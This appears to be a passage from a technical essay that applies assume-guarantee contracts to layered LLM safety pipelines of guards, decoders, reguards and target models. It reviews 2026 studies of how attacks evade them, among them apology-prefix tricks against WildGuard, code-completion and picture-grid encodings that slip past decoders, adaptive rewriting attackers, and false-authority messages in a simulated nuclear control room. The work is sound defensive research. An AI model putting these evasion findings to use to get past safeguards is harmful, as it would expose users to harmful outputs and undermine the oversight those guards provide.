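Participants found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of guards, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange guard. The exchange guard's rate per attempt was about half as high, but the counts are so small that a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about one time in four even if the two systems were equally robust. The systems also protected different target models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the guards. The exchange guard cost about 50% more to run but refused only 0.038%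 of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older pair. Exchange guards are probably better, though the explanation of how they defeat split-up attacks is more convincing than the counts.

A guard that reads the target model's answer depends on how the target writes. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" into otherwise unchanged harmful answers. WildGuard normally caught 67% of the harmful answers in their main test set. With that sentence at the start, it changed its verdict to harmless on 38% of the whole set, more than half of what it had caught. Unrelated sentences, including one about the capital of France, affected fewer than 1%.

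The training data probably explains this. WildGuard's data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful", so the guard could learn that apologetic wording means a safe answer. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers changed their verdicts on only about 5% of the set, about as often as for unrelated sentences. Feng and colleagues reduced the average for seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a few internal components.

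The apology experiments used edited stored answers, so they did not show whether attackers could make a live target apologise before complying. Even so, a guard's miss rate measured on one target's answers may not hold for another target that apologises more. Similarly, She et al. found that how often retrieved passages changed a guard's verdict depended on which model wrote the answers.

### The target's contract

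The target's contract is shorter. Again, the numbers are invented.

| Clause | How to check it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: the components in front remove at least 80% of the harmful requests that the target would answer | Find the requests that the target answers when it runs alone, then count how many of those the other components block | The full system gives harmful answers to many of the requests that the target answers alone |
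| Guarantee: the target alone answers at most 20% of harmful requests | Run it without the other components | Its refusal rate falls on the same test set |
| Guarantee: the target answers at least 99% of harmless requests | Run it on harmless requests, including sensitive ones | Users get refusals to harmless requests that the guard passed |

If all these clauses hold, at most 20% of 20%, or 4%, of harmful requests get harmful answers. The assumption about the guard has to cover its miss rate on the harmful requests that the target would answer, because its overall miss rate doesn't determine how many get past both. Suppose the target alone answers 10 out of 50 harmful requests, and the guard misses 10 of the 50. The number of successful attacks can be anywhere from zero, if the two groups don't overlap, to ten, if they are the same requests. Even a guard with a high block rate adds little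 if it mostly blocks requests that the target would have refused anyway.

The calculation also requires the target to behave the same way on a request whether or not a guard has checked it. That is reasonable when the guard can only block or pass. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a design in which the guard gives the target a risk label and an explanation instead of blocking, so the target must also guarantee that it will follow the advice. The paper proves a bound on the added risk: if the target fails to refuse 3% of the time when advised to, the expected risk is at most 3 percentage points higher than with a guard that blocks. The two designs are equally safe if the system forces a refusal.

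### A test in a simulated control room

The guard's behaviour can depend on the target in ways that neither contract mentions. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) tests language models as the operators of a simulated nuclear power plant. The same model plays all five agents that run the plant, including a senior operator with final command and a safety adviser who reviews decisions. An attacker can pose as a regulator, manager or supplier, or send messages through a compromised assistant. Each attack session has up to ten turns, and after each one the attacker gets a short summary of what happened. The attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so nobody has to judge whether text was harmful.

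Ten optional guardrail layers stand between the attacker and the plant. Among other things, they check the sender's signature, require two people to approve high-impact actions, require operators to cite a procedure, and prevent anyone from silencing certain alarms. A fixed classifier is always on and grades each proposed action by its potential impact.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. The attacks succeeded in 8.7% of sessions against Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% against GPT-5.4 mini, 11.4% against Qwen3.5 35B and 12.1% against Gemma 4 26B. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues describe the failures as nearly disjoint, but if the models failed independently at these rates, we would expect roughly the same result, with about 55 sessions defeating at least one model and almost certainly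 none defeating all four. They used only one random seed per model, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The finding about guardrails comes from a separate experiment, in which the attacker generated new messages against two of the models. These attacks succeeded much more often than the replayed ones, in 37.5% of sessions against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.7% against GPT-5.4 mini, and the order of the two models was reversed. The rates aren't directly comparable, because replayed messages can't adapt to the operators' responses and Lee and colleagues had filtered the recorded set. Still, a target's contract based only on replayed attacks could be far too optimistic.

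Turning on all ten guardrail layers lowered average attack success from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini, but raised it from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the change in each set-up, with each percentage based on about 72 sessions.

| Plant at start | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
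| Normal | Absent | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Absent | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

In Lee and colleagues' results, each model has at least one set-up where the guardrails helped and one where attack success rose. This doesn't support their claim that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the set-up. The average increase for Claude is also well within chance (p ≈ 0.6, if we treat the sessions as independent). The first row is the strongest evidence that the guardrails affect the two models differently, but it is the most extreme of four comparisons, and Lee and colleagues caution that it needs repeating with other seeds.

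The guardrails may work only when the operators' output takes a form the software can classify, such as an action request, a citation or an escalation. Claude may put more of its harmful decisions into ordinary prose, which the guardrails would not catch. This is a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by counting how many of each model's harmful turns took each form.

Another possible cause of the difference is the adviser, which runs on the same model as the operators. In the table, the guardrails had similar effects on the two models when the adviser was absent (−5.6 and −4.9 percentage points in normal operation, and +5.6 and +3.6 during the leak). The models differed only when the adviser was present. Lee and colleagues report from the logs that Claude as adviser approved many requests from people claiming false authority, while GPT vetoed the same requests. The two models therefore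 didn't really have the same defence. If unclassifiable prose were the main cause, we would expect the models to differ without the adviser too. But with only 72 sessions per cell, the adviser explanation also needs a larger test.

Under either explanation, the guard's contract would need another clause. If the guardrails need structured actions, the contract should state the assumption that the target produces them, and a team can check this by sampling harmful turns and counting how many the classifier recognised. If the adviser is responsible, the contract must name the adviser model, and a team should measure that model's approvals and vetoes separately from the operators' behaviour.

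## Contracts for the decoder and the reguard

The guard's contract assumes that the guard sees a request in a form that carries its meaning. When somebody encodes a request or puts it in a picture, the decoder has to make that assumption true. The reguard covers some of the cases where the decoder fails.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested WildGuard on sets of 100 harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic, and it blocked 28 to 30 in each set. When they gave it the plain request behind each attack instead, it blocked 98, and attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. They object to evaluations that supply the plain request, because a deployed guard never receives it. But 98 is a reasonable estimate of how many requests this guard could block behind a perfect decoder.

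### The decoder's contract

The limits below are again invented.

| Clause | How to check it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: the request is legible, in one of a listed set of encodings | Decode samples whose plain request is known | The restatement is vague, but the target answers the request |
| Guarantee: at least 95% of harmful requests stay recognisably harmful | Ask reviewers to label the restatement without the original | Reviewers label restatements of known harmful requests as harmless |
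| Guarantee: at most 1% of harmless requests start to look harmful | Do the same with harmless requests | The guard blocks a restatement but passes the same request in plain words |
| Guarantee: the decoder neither answers the request nor obeys it | Search restatements for answers, and for signs that the decoder followed instructions in the text | A restatement contains steps or code, or omits something because the text told it to |
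| Guarantee: the decoder reports when it fails or refuses | Count refusals and empty outputs on harmful requests | The guard receives an apology and passes it |

A request is legible if a person could read it in the image or work it out from the text. Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks that leave nothing to read, such as small changes to pixels or messages hidden in image data. The contract should also list the encodings, because a person and a given model can recover different things. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, loses no information, but neither of their target models ever restated a Base64 request correctly.

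The guarantee for harmful requests is weaker than a guarantee that their full meaning is preserved. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare 2,200 restatements with the original requests to measure how much meaning survived. Qwen2.5-VL kept the specific request in 41.6% of cases and InternVL3 in 51.4%. The table shows some of Qwen's results alongside WildGuard's results on the restatements.

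| Attack on Qwen2.5-VL | Restatement keeps the request | WildGuard blocks the restatement | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, WildGuard and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 44% | 92% | 47% | 1% |
| Formal logic | 18% | 83% | 26% | 4% |
| Classical Chinese | 27% | 46% | 15% | 8% |
| Base64 | 0% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Code completion | 4% | 27% | 59% | 46% |
| Text in a picture | 78% | 80% | 16% | 3% |
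| Picture grid | 16% | 29% | 34% | 31% |

WildGuard blocked 83% of the formal-logic restatements, although only 18% of them kept the specific request. A restatement can get the details wrong and still sound dangerous enough for the guard to block it. WildGuard also blocks many harmless requests, so its tendency to overblock probably explains some of the 83%. With code completion and the picture grid, the restatements neither kept the request nor triggered the guard, and the decoder barely reduced attack success.

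A team can check separately whether a decoder's restatements preserve a request's full meaning and whether they preserve its harmful intent. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) did this for 296 HarmBench requests translated from English into other languages. Its stricter audit accepted a translation only if both the full meaning and the harmful intent survived. Harmful intent survived in 93.6% to 100% of translations, depending on the language.

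The decoder can also make a harmless request look worse, so the contract needs a clause for harmless requests. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that machine translation can introduce toxic content as well as obscure it.

A less obvious problem is that the decoder may refuse. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested translating text before passing it to a toxicity classifier, and found that safety-tuned language models sometimes declined to translate harmful text. When Zhang and colleagues were preparing their attacks, GPT-4.1 mini refused to translate 26 of the 100 harmful requests into classical Chinese. If a decoder refuses, the guard receives only an apology, which contains nothing to flag. The pipeline could block every request that the decoder refuses, but then users would be refused whenever the decoder refuses needlessly.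 To avoid refusals, *SAID* (2025), another defence that extracts the intent behind a request, uses a neutral instruction that doesn't suggest the input may be harmful.

The decoder must not obey the text it decodes, because that text may contain instructions that would let an attacker choose what the guard reads. Both designs include an instruction not to comply, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the decoder will ignore the attacker's instructions, so a team still has to test whether it does.

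### The target does the decoding

In both *SAID* and the design of Zhang and colleagues, the target does the decoding, so the decoder's guarantees are specific to that target. On picture attacks, InternVL3's restatements kept the request 83% of the time and Qwen's 61%. On text encodings, Qwen did slightly better, with 19% against InternVL3's 13%. A team that changes the target has to measure the decoder again, even if it changes nothing else.

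Sharing one model between the decoder and the target is not always safe, because a model can carry out a request that it fails to restate faithfully. With code completion, Qwen's restatements kept the request only 4% of the time, yet the undefended model gave harmful answers to 59% of the same requests. When asked to restate the code, it described a programming task and left out the harmful part, which it then produced when asked to complete the code. The table does support sharing a model for Base64, which almost never worked on Qwen even without a defence. In that case, a target that can't decode a request can't answer it either.

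A larger decoder doesn't clearly fix this. Zhang and colleagues moved the restating step to Llama 3.3 70B, which has about ten times as many parameters, and changed nothing else. It restated all 40 harmful test prompts without refusing. They could compare the two decoders on nine of the eleven attacks, not including code completion. With the guard GuardReasoner-VL and the reguard on, the larger decoder cut the share of requests that at least one picture attack broke from 25% to 5%, almost entirely by handling the picture grid better. But the share that text attacks broke rose from 14% to 25%. The overall change wasn't significant for either guard they tried, and over-refusal rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

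The instruction's wording matters too. Zhang and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of the decoder's instructions with the same meaning. With WildGuard and no reguard, the best-of-suite rate on those nine attacks was 45% under the original wording and 28% and 39% under the paraphrases. Over-refusal rose from 63.5% to 78.5% and 75.5%. The better-looking paraphrase mostly made the guard stricter, since blocking rose by 13 points on attacks and 23 points on harmless requests. A decoder's contract should therefore cover a specific model with a specific instruction.

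### The target answers the original request

The guard's verdict on a restatement protects people only if the restatement looks harmful enough to flag whenever the target would give a harmful answer to the original. Code completion breaks this condition because the restatement looks harmless even though the original is harmful.

An attacker can also look for such requests deliberately. Zhang and colleagues built an automated attacker that revised each request up to eight times after seeing how the pipeline responded. Against WildGuard and the decoder, it succeeded on 38% of requests in one run and 31% in another, compared with 7% for a single attempt without feedback. With the reguard on, it succeeded on 25%. With the reguard off, the pipeline answered 94% of the final requests, but most of the answers were harmless because the rewriting had removed the harmful content along with the suspicious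 wording. This suggests that it is somewhat hard to make the restatement innocent while keeping the request dangerous, though 38% is still a high success rate for an attacker that used only text.

A defence can weaken the dependency by giving the target the text that it checked. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) generates five plainer rewrites of each request and has four language models score the original and every rewrite for risk from 0 to 10. The system blocks the request if any version averages 6 or more, and passes the original if every version averages below 3. In between, if the rewrites score higher on average than the original, the target receives the riskiest rewrite with a warning attached. This removes the gap for those doubtful requests, but the gap remains for requests that score below 3, because the target still gets the original. The pipeline of Zhang and colleagues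 would be much less useful if it did this for every request, because a user with a question about a photograph would get an answer to a two-sentence summary.

Another option is to watch how the target responds to the original request. In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) match passages of the request with passages of the answer as the target writes it, on the theory that an answer reveals the request's real purpose. Their system uses the target's internal activations to score the matched text for harm, and stops the answer if the score is too high. They report attack success of about 5% or less on HarmBench. This method doesn't depend on a restatement, but it needs access to the target's internals.

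### The reguard's contract

The reguard can recover meaning that the restatement lost if it was present in r, the text before decoding. It can't help if the transcription missed the request or if the guard doesn't recognise the request in its encoded form.

| Clause | How to check it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: r contains the whole legible request | Compare transcriptions with the known text of test pictures | Words visible in the picture are missing from r |
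| Assumption: the guard can recognise the harm in r without decoding | Run the guard on undecoded samples of each attack | The guard passes r, although the complete request is in it |
| Guarantee: the reguard blocks at least 70% of the harmful requests that pass the first run and meet both assumptions | Count how many of those requests the second run flags | The target answers requests that were readable in r |
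| Guarantee: the reguard blocks at most 0.5% of the harmless requests that pass the first run | Do the same with harmless requests | Over-refusal rises when the reguard is on |

Both guarantees concern requests that the first run passed, because blocking a request twice adds nothing. On the picture grid, WildGuard blocked 29 of 100 restatements, and adding the reguard raised the total to 84, so the reguard caught about 55 of the remaining 71, or 77%. On code completion, the total rose from 27 to 45, so the reguard caught about 25% of the remainder. On set theory and formal logic, it added nothing measurable.

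These results fit the two assumptions. On the picture grid, the transcription typically contained 75% of the request's content words, even when the restatement had lost the request. Code completion leaves the request in the text, but in a form most guards don't recognise. When Zhang and colleagues gave five guards the same harmful requests in both forms, the average block rate was 97.4% for plain text and 43.4% for code.

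Llama Guard 3 is the exception. It blocked 94% in both forms, so a reguard that uses it can cover code completion. But it also flagged 61% of harmless requests in the code format, compared with 10% in plain text. A team whose users send a lot of code should be careful with this guard, although the attack's format isn't typical of ordinary programming questions.

A team that blocks only when both runs flag a request, because blocking when either does seems excessive, can only let more requests through than it would with no reguard. The first run alone would have blocked every request that both runs flag. In a separate test with WildGuard, the best-of-suite rate was 38% when either flag was enough to block, 61% with the first run alone, and 76% when both runs had to agree.

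### What each step contributes

If a guard blocks more attacks with the decoder in front of it, either the transcription or the restatement could be responsible. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues measured how often guards blocked six kinds of picture attack in five set-ups: the guard alone, the guard on the raw transcription, the guard on a paraphrase of the transcription without any decoding, the guard on the decoded restatement, and the guard on both the restatement and the transcription.

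With WildGuard on Qwen, transcription raised the block rate from 9% to 92% on attacks and from 0% to 69% on harmless pictures. Paraphrasing the transcription lowered these rates to 42% and 46%. Decoding the transcription instead of only paraphrasing it added 27 points on attacks and 2 on harmless requests. The table gives the changes for all five guards in percentage points, with each entry rounded separately.

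| Change in block rate | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 | ThinkGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a view: transcribe the picture | +84 | +80 | +70 | +69 | +17 |
| Rewriting: paraphrase the transcription | −51 | −45 | −47 | −43 | −42 |
| Comprehension: decode instead of paraphrasing | +27 | +26 | +27 | +27 | +25 |
| Re-screening: add the reguard | +26 | +21 | +25 | +23 | +21 |
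| Harmless requests: transcribe the picture | +69 | +70 | +9 | +26 | +28 |

Transcription gave by far the largest gain, mostly for the four guards that can't take pictures. GuardReasoner-VL can, so it gained much less. Zhang, Guan and colleagues had shown that WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests when they were typed as text, but none when they were presented as pictures. It also blocked none of the harmless pictures, since no picture ever reached it.

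A guard's inability to read pictures protects harmless users from being wrongly flagged. Once transcription lets the guard read them, it makes its usual mistakes, and how many it makes varies widely between guards. With transcription, Llama Guard 3 flagged 70 points more of the attacks and 9 points more of the harmless requests, while Qwen3Guard flagged 80 points more of the attacks and 70 points more of the harmless requests. A team therefore has to measure the increase in false alarms for the specific guard it plans to use.

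The middle two rows, added together, show that the decoder's restatement lowered the block rate by 16 to 24 points compared with the raw transcription. On average, the transcription contained 79.6% of the content words in the original request, the decoded restatement 39.6%, and the paraphrase 25.0%. A restatement can use different words for the same thing, so a 40-point drop in word recall doesn't mean that 40% of the meaning was lost. But the guards also blocked less, which suggests that the restatement left out much of the information they needed.

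The reguard then added 21 to 26 points, slightly more than the restating step had taken away. For picture attacks, it mainly returned the transcription to the guard.

Restating is useful because it softens the wording of harmless requests. In another test with WildGuard on Qwen, removing the restating step cut the average success of five picture attacks from 12.0% to 2.4%, but raised over-refusal on pictures from 57% to 76%. The reguard undoes this benefit, because if the guard flags a harmless transcription, the pipeline blocks the request however mildly the decoder restated it.

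Only the Qwen results separate the effect of rewriting from that of comprehension. The comparison didn't work on InternVL3 because, when Zhang and colleagues asked it to paraphrase, it copied the picture's text almost word for word. The gain from transcription did recur on InternVL3 for both guards they tested with it, at 70 points for Llama Guard 3 and 16 for GuardReasoner-VL.

### Five guards on two targets

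In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whole pipelines. They put each of the five guards in front of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B in three set-ups: the guard alone, the guard with the decoder, and the guard with the decoder and reguard. They tested each of the 30 resulting configurations on 100 harmful requests under all eleven attacks, and on 300 harmless requests, sent once as text and once as pictures. The cells below give percentages for the three set-ups in that order.

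| Guard | Qwen: best-of-suite rate | Qwen: over-refusal | InternVL3: best-of-suite rate | InternVL3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89 | 26 | 94 | 60 |
| WildGuard | 77 → 68 → 43 | 48 → 62 → 83 | 86 → 70 → 49 | 75 → 82 → 89 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 → 68 → 50 | 49 → 62 → 83 | 83 → 76 → 55 | 76 → 84 → 91 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 → 71 → 63 | 65 → 59 → 85 | 88 → 76 → 69 | 82 → 84 → 91 |
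| Llama Guard 3 | 66 → 78 → 49 | 29 → 33 → 36 | 82 → 81 → 61 | 59 → 63 → 64 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 → 81 → 58 | 44 → 47 → 62 | 83 → 81 → 62 | 72 → 73 → 82 |

The full pipeline beat the guard alone in all ten pairings, by 17 to 37 points, and every gain was statistically significant. It also raised over-refusal in all ten, by 4 to 35 points. The decoder needed about 2.2 times as many calls to the target as a guard alone and took 1.9 times as long.

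The decoder alone gave much less protection than the per-attack results suggest. With WildGuard on Qwen, it cut the success rate of the set theory attack from 12% to 1% and that of formal logic from 14% to 4%, and most picture attacks fell to single digits. But code completion stayed at about 46% and the picture grid at 31%, so an attacker who tried every attack could still break 68% of the requests.

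With WildGuard alone, Qwen's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that got no answer, was 79% for text and 17% for pictures. Adding the decoder lowered the rate for text to 68% but raised the rate for pictures to 57%.

For Llama Guard 3 on Qwen, the decoder made the system less safe. The guard alone blocked nearly all the code attacks, and only 2% succeeded. The decoder turned the code into bland prose, the guard blocked just 21% of the restatements, and attack success on code rose to 49%. This raised the best-of-suite rate from 66% to 78%. The reguard gave the guard the code back, and the best-of-suite rate fell to 49%. This case shows why the decoder needs a contract. The decoder replaced input that the guard could judge with input that it couldn't, and tests of the guard alone would have missed the problem.

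The table also shows that none of the 30 configurations had both a best-of-suite rate of at most 40% and over-refusal below 70%. WildGuard with the full pipeline on Qwen came within three points of the attack limit but refused 83% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 refused only 36% but let through 49% of attacks. Adjusting the guards' thresholds doesn't help much. When Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold for each guard alone on Qwen, the lowest best-of-suite rate with over-refusal at or below 60% was 56%.

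Other defences may still reach the region, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In tests by Wang and colleagues, their defence stopped an average of 91% of attacks on one target and 100% on another, with over-refusal of 8% and 12% on the same benchmark of harmless requests. They used only three attacks, all in text. Even if no two attacks had worked on the same request, the best-of-suite rate on the weaker target would have been about 26%, well inside the region that Zhang and colleagues found empty.

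Part of the difference surely comes from the attacks, because the hardest ones for Zhang and colleagues were a picture grid and code. Another part comes from the target models, which refused only about 6% and 10% of the harmless requests when undefended, compared with 26% for Qwen and 60% for InternVL3. But the defence added only about 2 points of over-refusal, which is impressive on a benchmark this provocative. Testing it on all eleven attacks would be useful.

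### Adding a paraphrase-and-vote defence

Zhang and colleagues found one combination that beat all 30 configurations on safety. SemanticSmooth, the paraphrase-and-vote defence, has nearly the opposite weaknesses to the decoder. On Qwen, it cut the success rate of the code-completion attack from 59% to 2%, because a paraphrased program no longer runs. But it raised the success rate of the picture-grid attack from 34% to 51%, because it paraphrases only the typed text.

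The full WildGuard pipeline served as a gate, and SemanticSmooth answered whatever passed. The best-of-suite rate fell from 43% to 30%, and over-refusal stayed at about 84%. Without the reguard, adding SemanticSmooth lowered the best-of-suite rate from 72% to 55% and left over-refusal at 64%.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. SemanticSmooth protected 24 requests that the pipeline alone had failed on and exposed 11 that the pipeline alone had handled, which gives p = 0.04 before correction for multiple tests. The two results also came from separate runs, and Zhang and colleagues tried only one guard and one target. An earlier version of the test gave 21%, but it let SemanticSmooth's voting step read the unencoded request.

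Even at 30%, the combination refuses five out of six harmless requests in the benchmark. It also makes about five extra calls to the target for every request that passes the gate. It is good evidence that different kinds of defence can compensate for each other's weaknesses, but it is not fit to deploy as it is.

### How far these results carry

The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole grid, individual best-of-suite rates moved by up to 10 points, so a gap of a few points between two guards means little. But on 100 harmful requests that they hadn't used while designing the pipeline, the reguard lowered the rate by an average of 18 points, compared with 19 on the original set. The decoder alone lowered it by 10 points on the new requests, compared with 5 on the original set.

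Both targets are open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger target might transcribe and restate more faithfully, but it might also be better at carrying out encoded requests, and it's hard to predict which effect would be larger. The over-refusal figures come from one deliberately provocative benchmark, so even the ranking of the guards might change on ordinary traffic.

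The most serious limitation is that the results depend heavily on one attack, code completion. Zhang and colleagues made 20 comparisons, ten for adding the decoder and ten for adding the reguard, and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. Eight of the reguard's ten improvements were significant, and none of the decoder's were. They then repeated the analysis eleven times, leaving out a different attack each time. When they left out code completion, nine of the decoder's improvements were significant, but only two of the reguard's were.

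The conclusion that the reguard helps and the decoder doesn't therefore depends largely on the code-completion attack. The decoder raised that attack's average success from 36% to 52% across the ten pairings, which hid its gains on the other attacks, and adding the reguard lowered it to 32%. If a team's product can't receive code, the decoder alone may be worth having, and the reguard may not justify the extra refusals it causes. Most general-purpose assistants accept code, so the results that include code completion are the better guide for them.

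## Checking that the four contracts fit together

All four components now have contracts, so a team can check on paper whether together they guarantee what the contract for the whole system requires. The check takes little work and can expose a missing clause before anybody builds the pipeline. To keep the logic simple, we first assume that every guarantee is exact, so that a guard meant to flag recognisable harm always does. We bring the rates back when we compare the result with the system contract.

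### Canonical form, refinement and composition

The rules come from the 2007 report by Benveniste and colleagues, who first put each contract into *canonical form* by replacing its guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A. For the refrigerator, this adds to G every run in which the kitchen is outside 10–32 °C, including the one in the hot garage where the food spoiled. The same machines satisfy the contract as before, but the condition shortens to M ⊆ G.

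A contract (A, G) *refines* another contract (A′, G′) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

For example, a contract that promises 4 °C in any kitchen between 5 and 35 °C refines the original refrigerator contract. A machine that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the original, since M ⊆ G ⊆ G′, so a manufacturer can safely use it as a replacement.

*Composition* gives the contract for two components that run together:

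G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The system guarantees everything that either component guarantees. It doesn't always need both assumptions, because one component sometimes makes the other's assumption true. The extra term in A allows for this. Suppose the kitchen has an air conditioner that guarantees a temperature between 10 and 32 °C as long as the power is on. Every run with the power on is then in A. If either appliance breaks its guarantee, the extra term puts the run in A. If both keep their guarantees, the kitchen stays in range, so both assumptions hold and the run is in A₁ ∩ A₂, which is part of A. The owner therefore only has to keep the power on, because the air conditioner has discharged the refrigerator's assumption.

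A includes runs in which an appliance breaks its guarantee. This is harmless because those runs can't happen if both appliances satisfy their contracts.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose M₁ satisfies the first contract and M₂ the second. In canonical form, that means M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂. When the two components run together, only runs that both of them allow can happen, so the system is M₁ ∩ M₂. It follows that

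M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂ = G

and the system satisfies the composed contract. Nobody had to test the two components together. But the result is only useful if the environment satisfies A, so most of the work lies in finding out what A contains.

### A system that assumes no double failure

Benveniste and colleagues illustrate their method with a control unit and a monitoring unit. The control unit receives two signals, a and b, and sends a signal x that should be on only when both a and b are on. If the control unit has a fault, f₁, it ignores a and sets x equal to b. The monitoring unit receives a and x and produces the system's output, y. It normally sets y equal to x, but it switches y off if x is on while a is off, because this means the control unit has failed. If the monitoring unit has a fault, f₂, it leaves y on in that case.

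The dangerous outcome is y being on while a is off. The table shows what happens when a is off and b is on.

| Control unit | Monitoring unit | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | off | off |
| Faulty | Working | on | off |
| Working | Faulty | off | off |
| Faulty | Faulty | on | on |

Benveniste and colleagues write two contracts for this system. One assumes that the control unit works, and guarantees that y is on exactly when a and b are both on. The other assumes that the monitoring unit works, and guarantees that y is never on while a is off. Since both contracts describe the same system, they combine by a different rule, the *greatest lower bound*. With both contracts in canonical form, it is

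G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = A₁ ∪ A₂

The combined contract assumes only that at least one of the two units works. Each promise still applies only when its own assumption holds.

This rule suits backups better than composition does. Composition combines the guarantees of all the components, so the result holds only if every assumption that no other component discharges is true. But a backup is most useful when an assumption other than its own has already failed.

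The contract does not make a double failure unlikely. A single power surge could damage both units, and the engineers would have to rule that out separately. The same concern applies to a guard and a reguard that run the same model.

### Composing the four components

Here are the four contracts in a simplified, exact form for a single harmful request. Each letter stands for the set of runs in which its statement is true.

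| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | L: the request is legible and in a listed encoding | K: the restatement keeps the harm recognisable |
| Guard | K | F: the guard flags the restatement |
| Reguard | V: the transcription shows the request in a form that the guard can recognise | R: the guard flags the transcription |
| Target | Q: the request is of a kind that the target reliably refuses | N: the target gives no harmful answer |

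The decoder and guard fit together as the air conditioner and refrigerator do. The guard assumes K, and the decoder guarantees K whenever L holds. The composed contract therefore assumes only L and guarantees that the guard flags the request.

The reguard is a backup, so the greatest lower bound is the right rule for adding it. The pipeline blocks the request if either run flags it, and at least one run does so whenever L or V holds. Adding the target in the same way gives a system that produces no harmful answer as long as at least one of L, V and Q holds. The system's assumption on the environment is therefore L ∪ V ∪ Q, the no-double-failure assumption with three parts.

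If the guard keeps its contract, a harmful answer requires the decoder to lose the meaning in the restatement, the reguard to pass the transcription and the target to comply, all on the same request. If the harm were still recognisable in the restatement, the guard would block it. Code completion often met all three conditions in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

Real guards also miss some restatements in which the harm is obvious. A team should log the restatements so that it can distinguish these misses from decoder failures, which need a different repair.

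The full contracts have more assumptions than this simplified version. The next table goes through them.

| Assumption | What discharges it |
|---|---|
| Decoder: the request is legible and in a listed encoding | Nothing. The attacker chooses the encoding. |
| Guard: the view carries the request's meaning | The decoder, if the request is legible and in a listed encoding |
| Guard: inputs resemble those used for calibration | Nothing, unless the team calibrates the guard on this decoder's restatements |
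| Guard: the verdict concerns what the target will act on | The decoder, if it keeps the harm in every request that the target would answer |
| Reguard: the transcription contains the whole request | Automatic for typed text. For pictures, no clause in the decoder's contract covers it. |
| Reguard: the guard can recognise the harm without decoding | Nothing. It depends on the guard and the encoding. |
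| Target: the other components remove at least 80% of the harmful requests that it would answer | Nothing, with the limits as written |

The last row fails because the harmful requests that get past the other components may be the same ones the target answers. The decoder may lose the harm in 5% of harmful requests and the guard may miss 5% of the rest, so just under 10% can pass the first run. The reguard may catch none of these, because its guarantee covers only requests that meet its own assumptions. The target is allowed to answer 20% of harmful requests when it runs alone. If everything that got through is among that 20%, the other components have removed only about half of what the target would answer.

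The last step is to check whether the composed contract refines the system contract. It doesn't, for at least three reasons.

- The system contract allows an attacker to spend 40 hours revising attacks. That attacker can leave the listed encodings, so the composed contract assumes more than the system contract does. The team can't derive the clause on adaptive attacks from the component contracts and has to test it.
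- The system contract limits over-refusal to 2%. The components' own limits on harmless requests are 1% for the decoder, 1% for the guard, 0.5% for the reguard and 1% for the target, which could add up to 3.5%. Backups don't help here, because a single component is enough to refuse a request.
- No component has a clause on response time, although the decoder and reguard both add extra steps.

The team could fix the second and third problems by tightening the limits and adding clauses, before it has run anything.

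### Deriving what a missing component must guarantee

The same algebra can be used in reverse by a team that has a system contract (A, G) and some existing components with a composed contract (A′, G′). The *quotient* is the least demanding contract for the missing component that still makes the system work. With everything in canonical form, it is

assumption: A ∩ G′

guarantee: (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)

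The missing component may rely on the system's environment and on the existing components' guarantees. It must achieve the system's goal, G, and keep the existing components' assumptions, A′, true. Engineers who write a component's requirements by hand tend to forget that it must keep A′ true.

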